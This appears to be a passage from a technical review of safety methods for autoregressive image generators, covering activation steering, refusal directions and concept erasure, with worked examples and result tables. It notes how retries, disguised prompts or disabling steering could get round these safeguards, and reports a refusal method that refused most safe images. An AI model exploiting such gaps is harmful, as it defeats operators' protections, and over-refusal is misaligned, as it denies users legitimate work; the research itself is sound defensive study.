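This calculation ignores false alarms and treats the attempts as independent. If m is 10 percent, retrying raises the risk only from 1 to 1.1 percent for an innocent request like the coach's, where p might also be 10 percent. For a hostile prompt with p at 90 percent, it raises the risk from 9 to 47 percent. Allowing the coach one retry with a changed plan is reasonable, but allowing unlimited retries with the same prompt would give an attacker a nearly even chance of success.

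A retry can sometimes reuse part of the earlier picture. Park and colleagues keep the approved top of a picture and continue with a prompt that says what belongs in the rest. On their test of prompt matching, this scored 0.564, compared with 0.502 when they rewrote the prompt before drawing. The coach's system could keep the head and shoulders and specify a blue swimsuit below. The danger is that the rows it keeps already make a nude more likely, so the picture would need the same checks again.

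The software can use a coarse-to-fine model to redraw a single region. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* shows VAR keeping the tokens outside a masked area and generating only those inside it. But the first token covers the entire picture, including the part that caused the stop, so the problem may return if the software keeps that token, and the rest of the picture may change if it doesn't.

If the retry fails too, the system can leave a gap, rewrite any sentence that relies on the missing picture and go on to step two. For the most serious categories, such as sexual images of children, it should neither retry nor continue.

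## Can a token-based generator be steered from the inside?

Software could alter the generator's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, so that the model finishes an acceptable picture instead of stopping partway and leaving the user without one. Han and Lee's controller does something similar for diffusion models by correcting the noise they predict. A token-based generator doesn't predict noise, but it does have activations, and researchers already change what language models write by altering theirs.

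### A direction made from pairs

The simplest method adds the same list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at every step. To find one for happiness, Zeng and colleagues take pairs of inputs that differ only in that respect, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". They run each input through the model, record its activation h at layer ℓ, subtract the sad one from the happy one, and average the differences over all N pairs:

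$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell}-h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the happy chef has the activation (5, 2) and the sad chef (2, −1), a difference of (3, 3). A happy teacher has (1, 6) and a sad teacher (−2, 1), a difference of (3, 5). The average of the two differences is (3, 4). Both activations in a pair contain what the model encodes about chefs or teachers, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

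The team then scales the vector to length 1, which turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), and adds it during generation with a strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

With α = 10, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (8, 9), and the output should be happier. With α = −10, it becomes (−4, −7), and the output should be sadder. If α is too large, the activations end up far from any that occurred in training, and the model produces incoherent text or broken images.

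Steering uses the same formula for text and image tokens, so a happiness vector made from sentences can be added directly to the activations of image tokens. It will have the right effect only if the model encodes happiness in roughly the same direction in text and images.

### From sentences to pictures and back

Zeng and colleagues tested this on three open models that generate text and images with the same weights: UniAR, the much larger Emu3.5, and the seven-billion-parameter Liquid. They chose eight concepts: happy or sad, young or old, clean or dirty, peaceful or chaotic, small or large, near or far, left or right, and red or blue. Each concept had 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images. To make an image pair, they generated a neutral picture and had an editing model change it in both directions, for example into a smiling and a sad version of the same portrait.

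They added each vector to all the tokens the model generated, in a block of neighbouring layers a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. The prompts were neutral, such as a portrait of someone with a relaxed expression. A judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then compared the steered output with an unsteered one and picked the happier or the sadder of the two, without knowing which was steered. Ties counted as failures. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures the judge's success over the whole range of steering strengths.

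To measure transfer, the team divided the score of the borrowed vector by the score of the vector that came from the same kind of output:

$$\text{recovery on images}=\frac{\text{score of the text vector on images}}{\text{score of the image vector on images}}$$

Recovery on text is the reverse. The table gives the averages over the concepts.

| Model | Layers | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
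|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | Early | 82% | 96% |
| UniAR | Middle | 84% | 74% |
| UniAR | Late | 80% | 83% |
| Emu3.5 | Early | 115% | 46% |
| Emu3.5 | Middle | 123% | 59% |
| Emu3.5 | Late | 95% | 87% |
| Liquid | Early | 107% | 37% |
| Liquid | Middle | 129% | 39% |
| Liquid | Late | 124% | 91% |

The two averages for UniAR's middle layers, 84 and 74 percent, cover different sets of concepts. The first includes left and right, for which the text vector recovered only 7 percent of the effect on images. Over the other seven concepts, text vectors recovered about 95 percent. The second average leaves out left and right because even a vector made from text hardly changed what the model wrote about them, so there was nothing to compare with. Vectors made from images transferred poorly to text for size (18 percent) and colour (47 percent).

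The method may be why steering failed for left and right. Kang (2026) reports in *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* that spatial relations are among the abilities that transfer between understanding and generating images. A model could share this kind of ability between its two kinds of output without storing it as a single direction.

Steering reduces the quality of images less than that of text. At 60 percent of the strength range, the judge found the concept in images nearly as often as at any strength, and the images kept about 90 percent of their normal coherence. At the strength where steering worked best for text, fluency fell to about three quarters of its normal level, and it collapsed at higher strengths.

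### Why some borrowed vectors beat the native ones

Liquid's recovery of 129 percent is high largely because the denominator, the image vectors' score, is low, so it does not necessarily mean that Liquid takes instructions about pictures better from text than from pictures. In the middle layers, the image vectors scored only 0.43 on Liquid's own images and 0.44 on Emu3.5's, compared with 0.83 on UniAR's. A text vector that scored 0.50 would have a recovery of 116 percent in Liquid (0.50 ÷ 0.43) but only 60 percent in UniAR (0.50 ÷ 0.83).

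Multiplying the average recoveries by these scores gives a rough idea of how well the text vectors actually worked on images: about 0.70 in UniAR, 0.54 in Emu3.5 and 0.55 in Liquid. UniAR was therefore probably the easiest to steer, even though it had the lowest recovery of the three. Zeng and colleagues also used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the steered pictures with reference pictures for each end of a concept. UniAR again came out ahead, with its pictures moving furthest towards the references, while those of Emu3.5 and Liquid mostly shifted by a few points out of 100.

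The image vectors may be weak in Emu3.5 and Liquid because their tokenizers learned to rebuild pixels, while UniAR's tokens come from an encoder trained to match images with language. Averaging over a whole picture probably weakens the vectors further, since a smile occupies only a few tokens. In both models, emotion vectors built from two random halves of the image pairs agreed with each other much less than the vectors for most other concepts did.

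This is still useful to developers, because pairs of sentences are far easier to make than pairs of pictures, and using them avoids creating pictures of forbidden subjects. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the vector from sentences was also usually better than the one from pictures.

### Where other studies found a barrier

Yu Wang and Sharon Li had reached a less hopeful result a few months earlier in *Do Unified Multimodal Models Think in One Space?* (2026). As Zeng and colleagues summarise it, vectors from text transferred well to images, but vectors for images worked poorly on text, and transfer was also limited in the autoregressive models Wang and Li tried. The pair mainly studied Bagel, which uses mostly separate weights for language and drawing. NVIDIA's *BAGEL* page lists it as two towers of seven billion parameters each.

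The two studies also measured text differently. Wang and Li scored answers to closed questions, while Zeng's team asked for a free description of a day in the city, where a concept can appear in any detail the model mentions. The result can depend on the test. A camera-height vector made from images left UniAR's free descriptions almost unchanged. But when the model had to complete "The shot was taken from" with "above" or "below", applying the vector at high strength raised the share of "below" from 15 to 89 percent. When asked directly whether the shot was taken from above or below, the model still answered "above" at every strength.

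In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of three unified models so that they would state something false in text, for example that apples are blue. They then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour. Across 2,971 such edits, the best combination of model and editing method produced a picture that matched the edit only 18.5 percent of the time. With one editing method, the model OmniGen2 gave the edited answer in text for 92 percent of the facts about relations, such as a person's occupation, but only 13 percent of its pictures for these facts matched the edit. This resembles the reverse of modal aphasia, in which a model can draw something but not describe it.

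Part of this gap arises because the edits were already fragile in text. An edit counted as successful in text if the model got the first token of the answer right on the exact sentence used for the edit. When the team placed the same object in a realistic scene, success in text fell by about 70 percent. A request for a picture also changes the wording.

The rest of the gap comes from the path between the two halves of these models. All three pass the language model's activations to a separate diffusion network that draws the picture. An edit can change the next word by shifting an activation only slightly, but a shift that small may be too weak to change the drawing, or may point in the wrong direction. In Ovis-U1, a fixed layer between the halves also compresses the activations and seems to lose much of the edit. When the team had Ovis-U1 write down the information it had about the object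 before drawing it, the share of correct pictures rose from 9.7 to 28.3 percent. The same step added less than one percentage point for BLIP3o-4B.

Steering avoids some of this path because it acts on the image tokens. Gao and colleagues' edits had to pass from the language model into a different network, whereas UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid use one network for both text and image tokens, so neither result refutes the other. A developer whose model uses separate networks should probably put a safety instruction into written reasoning before the image, while a developer with a single-network model has more reason to try a steering vector.

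Even inside a shared network, text and images have very different activations. Suppose sad and happy sentences have average activations of (0, 0) and (3, 4), while sad and happy pictures have (100, 50) and (102, 55). The happy picture is much closer to the sad picture than to the happy sentence, but moving from sad to happy changes the activations in nearly the same direction for both text and images. UniAR's middle layers show a similar pattern, though the directions match less closely. The average happy picture is 53 times further from the average happy sentence than from the average sad picture, and the two sad-to-happy directions have a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For size, near versus far, and left versus right, the similarity was close to zero.

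*Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why vectors from text worked best on images in the middle layers of all three models. In training, text and images pull a shared network's weights in conflicting directions, but the conflict is smaller in the middle layers, where the representations are more abstract, than in the first and last layers. This explanation doesn't predict the results for vectors from images, which worked best on text in UniAR's early layers and in the late layers of the other two models.

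### What a refusal vector would have to do

Zeng and colleagues did not test vectors for refusal, nudity, gore or any other safety-related concept. They hope that an intervention that makes a model's text safer would also make its images safer, but they leave testing this to later work, and their results give two reasons for caution.

One limitation is that the prompts were neutral. The happiness vector was applied to a person with a relaxed expression, so it only had to settle something the prompt left open. A safety vector usually has to override something the prompt asks for, and one example from the study suggests that this is harder. A vector made from English sentences and their French translations added mansard roofs, ornate squares and invented French-looking words to UniAR's pictures. But when the prompt placed the scene in East Asia, the scene stayed East Asian at every steering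 strength.

It is also unclear what refusal would look like, because image tokens have no obvious equivalent of a sentence that declines a request. The study shows that purely verbal concepts do take some visual form, though not always one anyone would have chosen. A vector for formal language put people in suits and replaced clutter with sparse, luxurious surroundings. The French vector also made people look more feminine. Adding a refusal vector to image tokens might produce an empty room, a stop sign, a person with a raised hand or plain noise, and only an experiment would show which.

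There is better evidence for refusal when the model receives a picture and answers in words. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* strengthens an existing tendency to refuse by measuring how far an activation h points along the refusal direction d, which has length 1, and pushing it further the same way:

$$\bar h = h + \alpha\,\langle h, d\rangle\, d$$

The angle brackets stand for that measurement. If h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the measurement is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so with α = 1 the activation moves by (1.2, 1.6). Used on its own, the method caused severe over-refusal. Activations for uploaded pictures pointed towards refusal whether or not the pictures were harmful, and at one layer of Gemma 3 the method made the model refuse 96.4 percent of safe ones.

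The remedy was to first subtract the model's average activation for randomly coloured images, which have no content. This separated harmful pictures from harmless ones much better. Text and images are also far apart in UniAR, so a method that measured refusal on generated image tokens would probably need a similar correction. A fixed vector doesn't need one, because subtracting one member of each pair from the other cancels any constant offset.

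### Conditioned Activation Transport

The closest experiment on safety in image generation is Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), by Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026). They tested it on Infinity, which builds an image from tokens, coarse to fine, and on the diffusion model Z-Image. Neither is a unified model, because neither writes text for the user.

The training data are 2,300 pairs of prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in 23 subcategories, such as nudity, torture, hate symbols and counterfeiting. In one pair, the safe prompt is for a spiderweb tattoo on a person's elbow, and the unsafe prompt is for the same tattoo with a swastika in the centre. As with the chefs, close pairs matter because the shared details, here the elbow and the web, cancel out.

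A fixed steering vector can fail if different unsafe subjects need opposite changes. Suppose a swastika needs a shift of (3, 0) and a bleeding wound a shift of (−3, 0). The average is (0, 0), so the vector does nothing. CAT therefore uses a small neural network, the map T, which looks at the current activation and calculates a shift for it. The steered activation is

$$z' = z + \alpha\, C(\bar z)\,\big(T(\bar z)-\bar z\big)$$

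Here z is the activation of one token, z̄ is the average over all the tokens in that layer, and α is the steering strength. C is a gate that is 1 when the average looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. Every token moves by the same amount when the gate is 1, and the picture continues unchanged when it is 0. The calculation repeats in each steered layer at every step, so the gate can open late if the unsafe content only appears then.

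Training adjusts T to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert z_s - T(z_u)\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert z_s - T(z_s)\rVert$$

z_u is the activation for the unsafe prompt, and z_s is the activation for its safe partner. The first term measures how far the shifted unsafe activation is from z_s. The second term penalises any movement of the safe activation, weighted by λ. If z_s is (3, 5) and the map moves the unsafe activation to (4, 4), the first term is about 1.41. If the map also moves the safe activation to (3, 6), that activation has moved a distance of 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is about 1.41 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.91.

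The team tried several gates. The oldest draws a box around the unsafe training examples and opens if every number in the average activation falls inside it. A box has corners that contain no unsafe examples, so harmless requests can land there. Chrabąszcz and colleagues proposed a tighter gate shaped like an ellipsoid:

$$C(\bar z)=1 \iff (\bar z-\mu_u)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_u^{-1}\,(\bar z-\mu_u)\le\eta$$

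where μ_u is the centre of the unsafe examples, Σ̂_u describes how far they spread in each direction, and η sets the size. A distance of 2 counts for little in a direction where the examples vary a lot and for much where they hardly vary.

### Safety and broken pictures

The team kept about 230 of the pairs for testing. A classifier, ShieldGemma 2, labelled the pictures from the unsafe prompts. To see whether steering also made the pictures for ordinary requests worse, the researchers generated pictures from harmless captions and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption.

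| Method | Infinity, unsafe | Infinity, match | Z-Image, unsafe | Z-Image, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.74% | 0.33 | 33.91% | 0.35 |
| Fixed vector | 12.17% | 0.32 | 9.57% | 0.34 |
| Linear-ACT | 2.61% | 0.16 | 2.61% | 0.22 |
| CAT | 4.78% | 0.32 | 6.96% | 0.33 |

Linear-ACT scales and shifts each number in the activation separately. It produced the fewest unsafe pictures on both models, but on Infinity it ruined the harmless ones. A version without a gate produced no unsafe pictures, with a match of 0.07, which is close to noise. Noise contains nothing unsafe for a classifier to flag, so ranking generators by safety score alone would put the worst one first.

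On Infinity, CAT reduced unsafe pictures from about 73 of 230 to 11, with almost no loss on harmless captions. The fixed vector left 28, so CAT's added complexity was justified there. On Z-Image, CAT left 16 and the fixed vector left 22, a difference that could easily be chance, and the fixed vector's pictures matched their captions slightly better.

The gates helped less than the design suggests. CAT's best result on Infinity used the older box gate, and its best on Z-Image used no gate. With the ellipsoid gate, 34.78 percent of Z-Image's pictures were unsafe for every method and at every strength, so the gate apparently almost never opened. That rate was slightly higher than without steering.

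CAT was also sensitive to its settings. For the version with the safety penalty, the team tried 48 combinations of gate, strength and λ on each model. On Infinity, only four kept unsafe pictures below 10 percent and the match at 0.30 or better. All four used the box and λ = 0.5. With the same box and λ at 0.25 or 0.75, between 21 and 31 percent of pictures were unsafe. It would be strange if the penalty worked well only in such a narrow range. Changing the strength doesn't require a new map, so the four good results may come from one lucky training run. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for choosing the settings. Its ungated results on Infinity are also identical for λ = 0.75 and no penalty, which looks like a copying mistake.

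Other features of the test favour the method. Gemini wrote ten pairs of prompts for each situation, such as a protest or a dentist's surgery, so if the team split the pairs at random, the training data contained prompts similar to almost every test prompt. The test included no prompts disguised to evade safeguards, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues warn that such prompts may get around steering. Even without steering, only a third of the explicitly unsafe prompts produced pictures that the classifier labelled unsafe. Some of the rest were probably harmless, but the classifier may also have missed some harmful ones. If so, steering could be credited with removing harm that it had only made less obvious.

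CAT faced a harder case when trained only on sexual content, where a simple direction might be enough. On Infinity, it lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 41 to 10 percent, but the match score on harmless captions fell from 0.32 to 0.22. The fixed vector kept the score at 0.32 but left 20 percent of pictures unsafe. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about 41 prompts, so each picture changes the result by more than two percentage points.

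Averaging over all tokens can also hide a small detail. If a swastika covers 10 of 1,000 tokens and changes each of their activations by 5, the average changes by only 0.05, so the gate may miss it. If the gate does open, it applies the same shift to the whole image, including the elbow and the wall behind it. The team acknowledges this limitation and suggests working on separate regions instead.

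### Words, pictures or both

Infinity and Z-Image each have one component that processes the prompt and another that builds the picture. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered the two components separately and together.

| Steered component | Infinity, unsafe | Z-Image, unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.74% | 33.91% |
| Text only | 30.43% | 2.17% |
| Vision only | 33.04% | 35.65% |
| Both | 4.78% | 6.96% |

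They conclude that reliable safety requires steering both the text and vision components. The results for Infinity support this, since steering either component alone had little effect. On Z-Image, steering the text component alone worked best. It left about 5 unsafe images out of 230, compared with 16 when both were steered, and the match with harmless captions was nearly the same (0.32 against 0.33). Adding the vision component seems to have made Z-Image less safe, so the conclusion holds only for Infinity.

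The difference may come from how the models use the prompt. Z-Image processes text and image in one stream, so a change to the text can affect the picture at every layer. In Infinity, the remaining traces of the request may be enough to restore the forbidden content unless a second intervention also corrects the picture. That would explain why two interventions that fail separately succeed together. The result could also be an accident of one training run, and the paper has no repeated runs to rule that out.

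Steering only the vision component failed on both models, while Zeng and colleagues changed pictures by steering only image tokens. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. "A person with a relaxed expression" allows a smile, but a prompt that names a swastika keeps pushing the model to draw one. It would therefore make sense to apply a safety vector in a unified model to the tokens of the request as well as those of the picture, but nobody has published a test of this.

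### An altered picture instead of an explanation

One of CAT's unsafe prompts describes a historical black-and-white photograph of two water fountains, one labelled "Whites" and the other "Colored". A history teacher could request that picture for a lesson on segregation. If CAT worked as intended, she would get two ordinary fountains. A refusal would be annoying, but the steered picture would leave out the subject of her lesson and still look like an answer to her request.

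Training pushes each unsafe activation toward the activation from its paired safe prompt, so at best the method produces the picture that the safe prompt would have produced. The loss has no term for declining, and the procedure always ends by decoding an image, so the user gets a substitute without being told. The better the method preserves the rest of the scene, the harder the change is to notice.

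A unified model could do better because it also writes, but a refusal vector would have to act before the model starts generating image tokens. The method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* steers at the first generated token and gets written refusals to uploaded pictures, so a similar method might work for requests to draw. Like refusal training, it would fail in software that inserts the start-of-image marker for the model.

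For requests where an altered picture is the right answer, the gate could trigger the missing notice. Whenever the gate opens, the software can record this and have the model add a sentence such as "I changed part of this picture automatically, so it may not show everything you asked for." The operator would have to choose how many openings are enough to trigger a notice, since the gate can open in every steered layer at every step. Without a gate, as in CAT's best run on Z-Image, the size of the shift could trigger the notice instead.

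A more useful sentence would name what changed. CAT can't provide that because it uses one map for everything from nudity to counterfeit tickets, but separate gates for each category could. The model could also compare the finished picture with the request, though it may or may not notice a missing sign. *The Narrow Gate* (2025) reports that models trained from the start to generate both text and images tend to pass visual information to the text through a single token after the picture, and a small change could be lost at that point.

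Steering is easy to undo, unlike a change to the weights or the codebook. An operator can lower the strength for one category, or switch it off for a verified history teacher, without retraining.

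## Can training remove a harmful subject from a token-based generator?

Anyone who downloads an open model can also switch off its steering. Concept erasure should be harder to undo, because the developer changes the model's weights or codebook so that the model no longer depicts a chosen subject. Researchers first developed erasure for diffusion models. Between June 2025 and June 2026, six teams published versions for token-based generators.

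### Why the diffusion methods transfer badly

In ESD, a well-known diffusion method, the model serves as its own teacher. A frozen copy looks at a half-finished picture x_t and predicts the noise twice, once with the forbidden subject c as the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅. The two predictions give a target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{tgt}} = \epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

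The term in brackets is what the subject adds to the prediction, and η sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. A second copy then learns to predict this target when the prompt is c. *EraseAnything++* (2026) adapts the idea to the flow-matching model Flux. It also weakens the model's attention to the subject, because changing the predictions alone can leave traces of the subject.

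One correction can affect the whole image in a diffusion model, but in a row-order model it affects only one small patch, and most patches have nothing to do with the forbidden subject. In *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) had to remove two features from a diffusion safety method before it would run on row-order models. One feature delays the correction until the layout has formed, which would leave the top of the image uncorrected in a row-order model. The other builds up a correction for the same patch over many steps, but a row-order model generates each patch only once.

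Many methods for diffusion models also edit the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Han and colleagues point out that token-by-token models such as LlamaGen don't have these layers. The coarse-to-fine model Infinity does, and UCE edits them by recalculating attention weights directly. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that UCE only lowered the number of sensitive body parts in Infinity's pictures from 158 to 122.

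Errors also spread, because each token depends on the ones before it. If the frozen copy generates one picture with the prompt and another without it, the two soon diverge, and the difference between their predictions no longer isolates the subject. When Shakibania and colleagues trained the model Liquid this way to forget Coca-Cola, its pictures became incoherent before the logo disappeared. Zhong and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Infinity, where errors in the coarse grids built up in the finer ones.

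### Windows of patches and pairs of pictures

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, presented the earliest of the six methods, for Janus-Pro. They found that training on randomly chosen patches damaged the pictures, and that erasing the word "nudity" had no effect on prompts with "naked". EAR therefore trains on varied pairs of prompts, one with the subject and one with a substitute, and adds up the error over a window W of neighbouring tokens before it changes any weights:

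$$L_W=\sum_{t\in W}\lVert h_t^{\text{new}}-h_t^{\text{sub}}\rVert^2$$

Here h_t^new is the trained model's internal output for token t when the prompt names the subject, and h_t^sub is the original model's output for the substitute prompt. If the total for a window falls below a threshold, EAR skips the window, since the subject is probably not there. The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

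On prompts that hint at nudity without always naming it, erasure cut the number of nude pictures from 888 to 382 out of 1,539. But FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones (lower is better), doubled from 25 to 50, a large loss of image quality. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Janus-Pro generates the same picture for many odd prompts, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, before and after erasure. A nudity detector will normally count that picture as safe, although the model has probably just failed to parse the prompt.

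VCE, the method from Han and colleagues, learns from pairs of finished pictures. LlamaGen first draws the forbidden subject. Another model describes the picture and leaves the forbidden part out of the description, and LlamaGen then draws a clean picture from what remains. Training makes the clean picture y⁺ more probable and the original y⁻ less probable:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

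x is the prompt, p_θ the model in training, p_ref the unchanged original, β the strength of the preference, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. |y| is the number of tokens in a picture. Without the division by |y|, training collapsed. VCE also deletes random words from the prompts, so that the model learns from the contrast between the pictures rather than from one wording.

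On 4,703 test prompts, VCE reduced the number of exposed body parts from 269 to 46. Breasts and genitals fell from 101 to 11, and less sensitive parts fell from 168 to 35. Zhong and colleagues treat ordinary parts such as feet as content a good method should keep, so part of VCE's improvement would count as damage in their test.

VCE sometimes made a model worse at drawing other subjects. After LlamaGen was trained to stop drawing cars, CLIP still recognised 97 percent of its pictures of dogs, cats, deer and horses. After it was trained to stop drawing dogs, CLIP recognised only 64 percent of its pictures of the other animals and cars. The figure was 93 percent when the subject to remove was cats, so similarity between animals doesn't explain the drop.

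### One training step in a row-order model

Shakibania and colleagues' method, Obliviate, keeps the idea of ESD but compares the two predictions on the same picture. Suppose the developer wants Liquid to forget the Coca-Cola logo. A frozen copy of Liquid draws a picture from the prompt "Coca-Cola logo", which gives 1,024 image tokens. At each position k, the frozen copy then scores every possible next token twice, with the prompt c and with an empty prompt. Both times it sees the same earlier tokens x_{<k} from the Coca-Cola picture. The target scores are

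$$z_k^{\text{tgt}}=z(x_{<k},\varnothing)-\eta\,\big(z(x_{<k},c)-z(x_{<k},\varnothing)\big)$$

and a standard function, softmax, turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose there are only two candidates for the next patch, one that continues the white lettering and one that is plain red. With the prompt, their scores are (2, 0), which give probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. With an empty prompt, their scores are (1, 1), so they are equally likely. With η = 1, the target is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which reverses the original probabilities to 12 and 88 percent.

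The copy in training sees the prompt and the same earlier tokens, and makes its own prediction p_k. The loss compares that prediction with the target at all N positions:

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_k^{\text{tgt}}\,\Vert\,p_k\big)$$

D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For the patch in the example, it starts at about 1.52. For a background patch that the prompt doesn't affect, the target equals the current prediction and the loss is 0, so training leaves that patch alone. The step ends by changing the weights slightly to lower the average loss. Thirty steps were enough to remove the logo on Liquid, while removing nudity took 1,000.

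Matching all the probabilities harms image quality less than training on the single best replacement token. In tests on removing nudity from Liquid, training on the single token raised FID (lower is better) from 14.2 to 23.2, while matching all the probabilities raised it to 15.4. Many different tokens can produce nearly the same patch, so training on only one changes the model more than necessary.

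Obliviate reduced detections of the Coca-Cola logo from 88–99 percent of pictures to about 5 percent or less on all three models. It did much worse on gore, where detections fell from 88 to 39 percent on Liquid and only from 95 to 78 percent on Janus-Pro. Gore may be harder to remove because blood can appear almost anywhere and in any shape, while a logo always looks much the same.

### One training step in a coarse-to-fine model

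S-VARE, from Zhong and colleagues, trains Infinity on 50 pairs of prompts. In one pair, c* describes a small wooden church in a dense forest, and c describes a small wooden cabin in the same forest. The original model draws the cabin as a series of grids, r_1, r_2 and so on. A copy of the model is then trained to predict the cabin's next grid from the church prompt and the cabin's earlier grids. Because the copy always starts from correct grids, its mistakes can't build up.

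Each of Infinity's tokens is a string of binary digits, 32 in this version, and the model predicts each digit separately. S-VARE counts a digit as wrong if the model gives the correct value a probability below one half. It ignores any token with less than a quarter of its digits wrong, because Infinity has already learned to correct small errors. A token with 6 wrong digits out of 32 therefore adds nothing to the loss, while one with 12 does. The erasure loss is

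$$L_{\text{erase}}=-\sum_i F_i\odot\log p_{\text{new}}(r_i\mid r_{<i},c^*)$$

where F_i is 1 for the tokens that count and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies them in one by one. A digit whose correct value has a probability of 0.2 adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61.

A further term protects the cabin. The copy also receives the cabin prompt, and its predictions have to stay close to the original model's:

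$$L_{\text{keep}}=\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(r_i\mid r_{<i},c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{new}}(r_i\mid r_{<i},c)\big)$$

Each training step changes the weights to lower the sum of the two losses. After 500 steps, a classifier found churches in 4.4 percent of the pictures that should have had one, down from 94.2 percent. It still recognised other objects almost as often as before (75.7 percent, compared with 76.0 percent). But those objects included things like golf balls and petrol pumps, which don't look much like churches, so mosques, chapels and castles would have been a harder test.

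SACE, from Yang and colleagues, changes the model's predictions only at Infinity's first grid, a single token, because the team believes the prompt's content is fixed there. It moves the scores for the forbidden prompt towards those for a neutral one, penalises predictions that become too uncertain, and holds the next three grids close to the original. Erasing at the first grid alone worked better than erasing at all of them, with 45 percent of a set of attack prompts still producing nudity, compared with 52 percent. But churches remained in 65 percent of pictures, down from 97 percent. This suggests that the first token does not fully determine the content, or that the change to it was too weak.

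The same paper casts doubt on S-VARE. Yang's team rebuilt the method for Infinity-8B, a larger model than the Infinity-2B that Zhong's team had used. People still saw nudity in 81 percent of pictures, and churches remained in 88 percent. The larger model may be harder to change, or the rebuilt version may differ from the original, since Yang's team worked without the original code. Zhong's paper links to published code, so running it on both models could settle the question.

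### Changing the codebook

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* leaves the network alone and edits the patterns that its tokens refer to. The model first draws pictures from risky prompts and judges for itself which ones are harmful. It rewrites those prompts with as few changes as possible and draws safe versions. The developer then looks up the codebook vectors of both pictures, subtracts the safe ones from the harmful ones, and averages the differences over all pairs. A standard decomposition finds the main directions in which harmful and safe pictures differ, and these form the columns of a matrix V. The edit removes those directions from every entry in the codebook W:

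$$W'=W\,(I-\lambda VV^{\top})$$

I is the identity matrix, which leaves an entry unchanged, and λ sets the strength of the removal. If an entry is (3, 4), the harmful direction is (1, 0), and λ = 1, the entry becomes (0, 4).

This makes pictures worse, so the developer next trains small corrections to the codebook on safe pictures, allowing only corrections that point away from the harmful directions. The developer then repeats the whole procedure with 100 more pairs. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. On Janus-Pro 1B, sexual content fell from 12 to 4 percent of pictures, and violence fell from 39 to 21 percent.

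The model's own verdicts were right for 78 to 91 percent of pictures, depending on the category. That is much better than most models did in UniSAFE, but the categories here were fairly obvious. Human labels helped with subtler categories such as fraud, where the unsafe share fell to 14 percent with them and 17 percent without. Mistakes in self-labelling can carry over into later rounds, according to the paper.

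A codebook may also be the wrong place for this edit. Nude pictures differ from clothed ones mainly in showing more skin, so the edit might change how the model draws faces and hands. The paper reports only a slight drop in overall quality but does not test portraits.

### Results by method

The table shows selected results. "Detected" is the share of pictures that still showed the subject, or a count of body parts where noted. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

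| Method and model | Subject removed | Detected, before and after | FID, before and after | Other subjects, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAR, Janus-Pro 7B | Nudity | 57.7% → 24.8% | 25.4 → 50.4 | – |
| EAR, Janus-Pro 7B | Churches | 100% → 11% | 25.4 → 29.6 | – |
| VCE, LlamaGen | Nudity | 269 → 46 parts | – | – |
| VCE, LlamaGen | Dogs | – → 19.8% | – | Animals and cars recognised: – → 63.8% |
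| S-VARE, Infinity-2B | Nudity | 158 → 5 sensitive parts | 31.1 → 32.8 | Ordinary body parts: 112 → 57 |
| S-VARE, Infinity-2B | Churches | 94.2% → 4.4% | 31.1 → 31.5 | Objects recognised: 76.0% → 75.7% |
| SACE, Infinity-8B | Nudity | 97.7% → 17.5% | 25.3 → 23.5 | Ordinary body parts: 529 → 375 |
| SACE, Infinity-8B | Churches | 97.0% → 65.0% | 25.3 → 24.9 | Objects recognised: 73.2% → 67.7% |
| Obliviate, Liquid | Nudity | 45.8% → 3.7% | 14.2 → 15.4 | – |
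| Obliviate, Janus-Pro | Gore | 94.7% → 77.8% | 12.4 → 14.2 | – |
| Codebook, Janus-Pro 1B | Sexual content | 12% → 4% | 68.8 → 70.7 | – |

These rows can't be ranked against each other. Unaltered Janus-Pro has an FID of about 12, 25 or 68 depending on the paper, because the teams used different reference pictures and sample sizes. The prompts and detectors also differ. CLIP had to assign every picture to one of five classes, so it would label about a fifth of meaningless pictures as dogs by chance. The 19.8 percent for dogs therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the pictures contained one.

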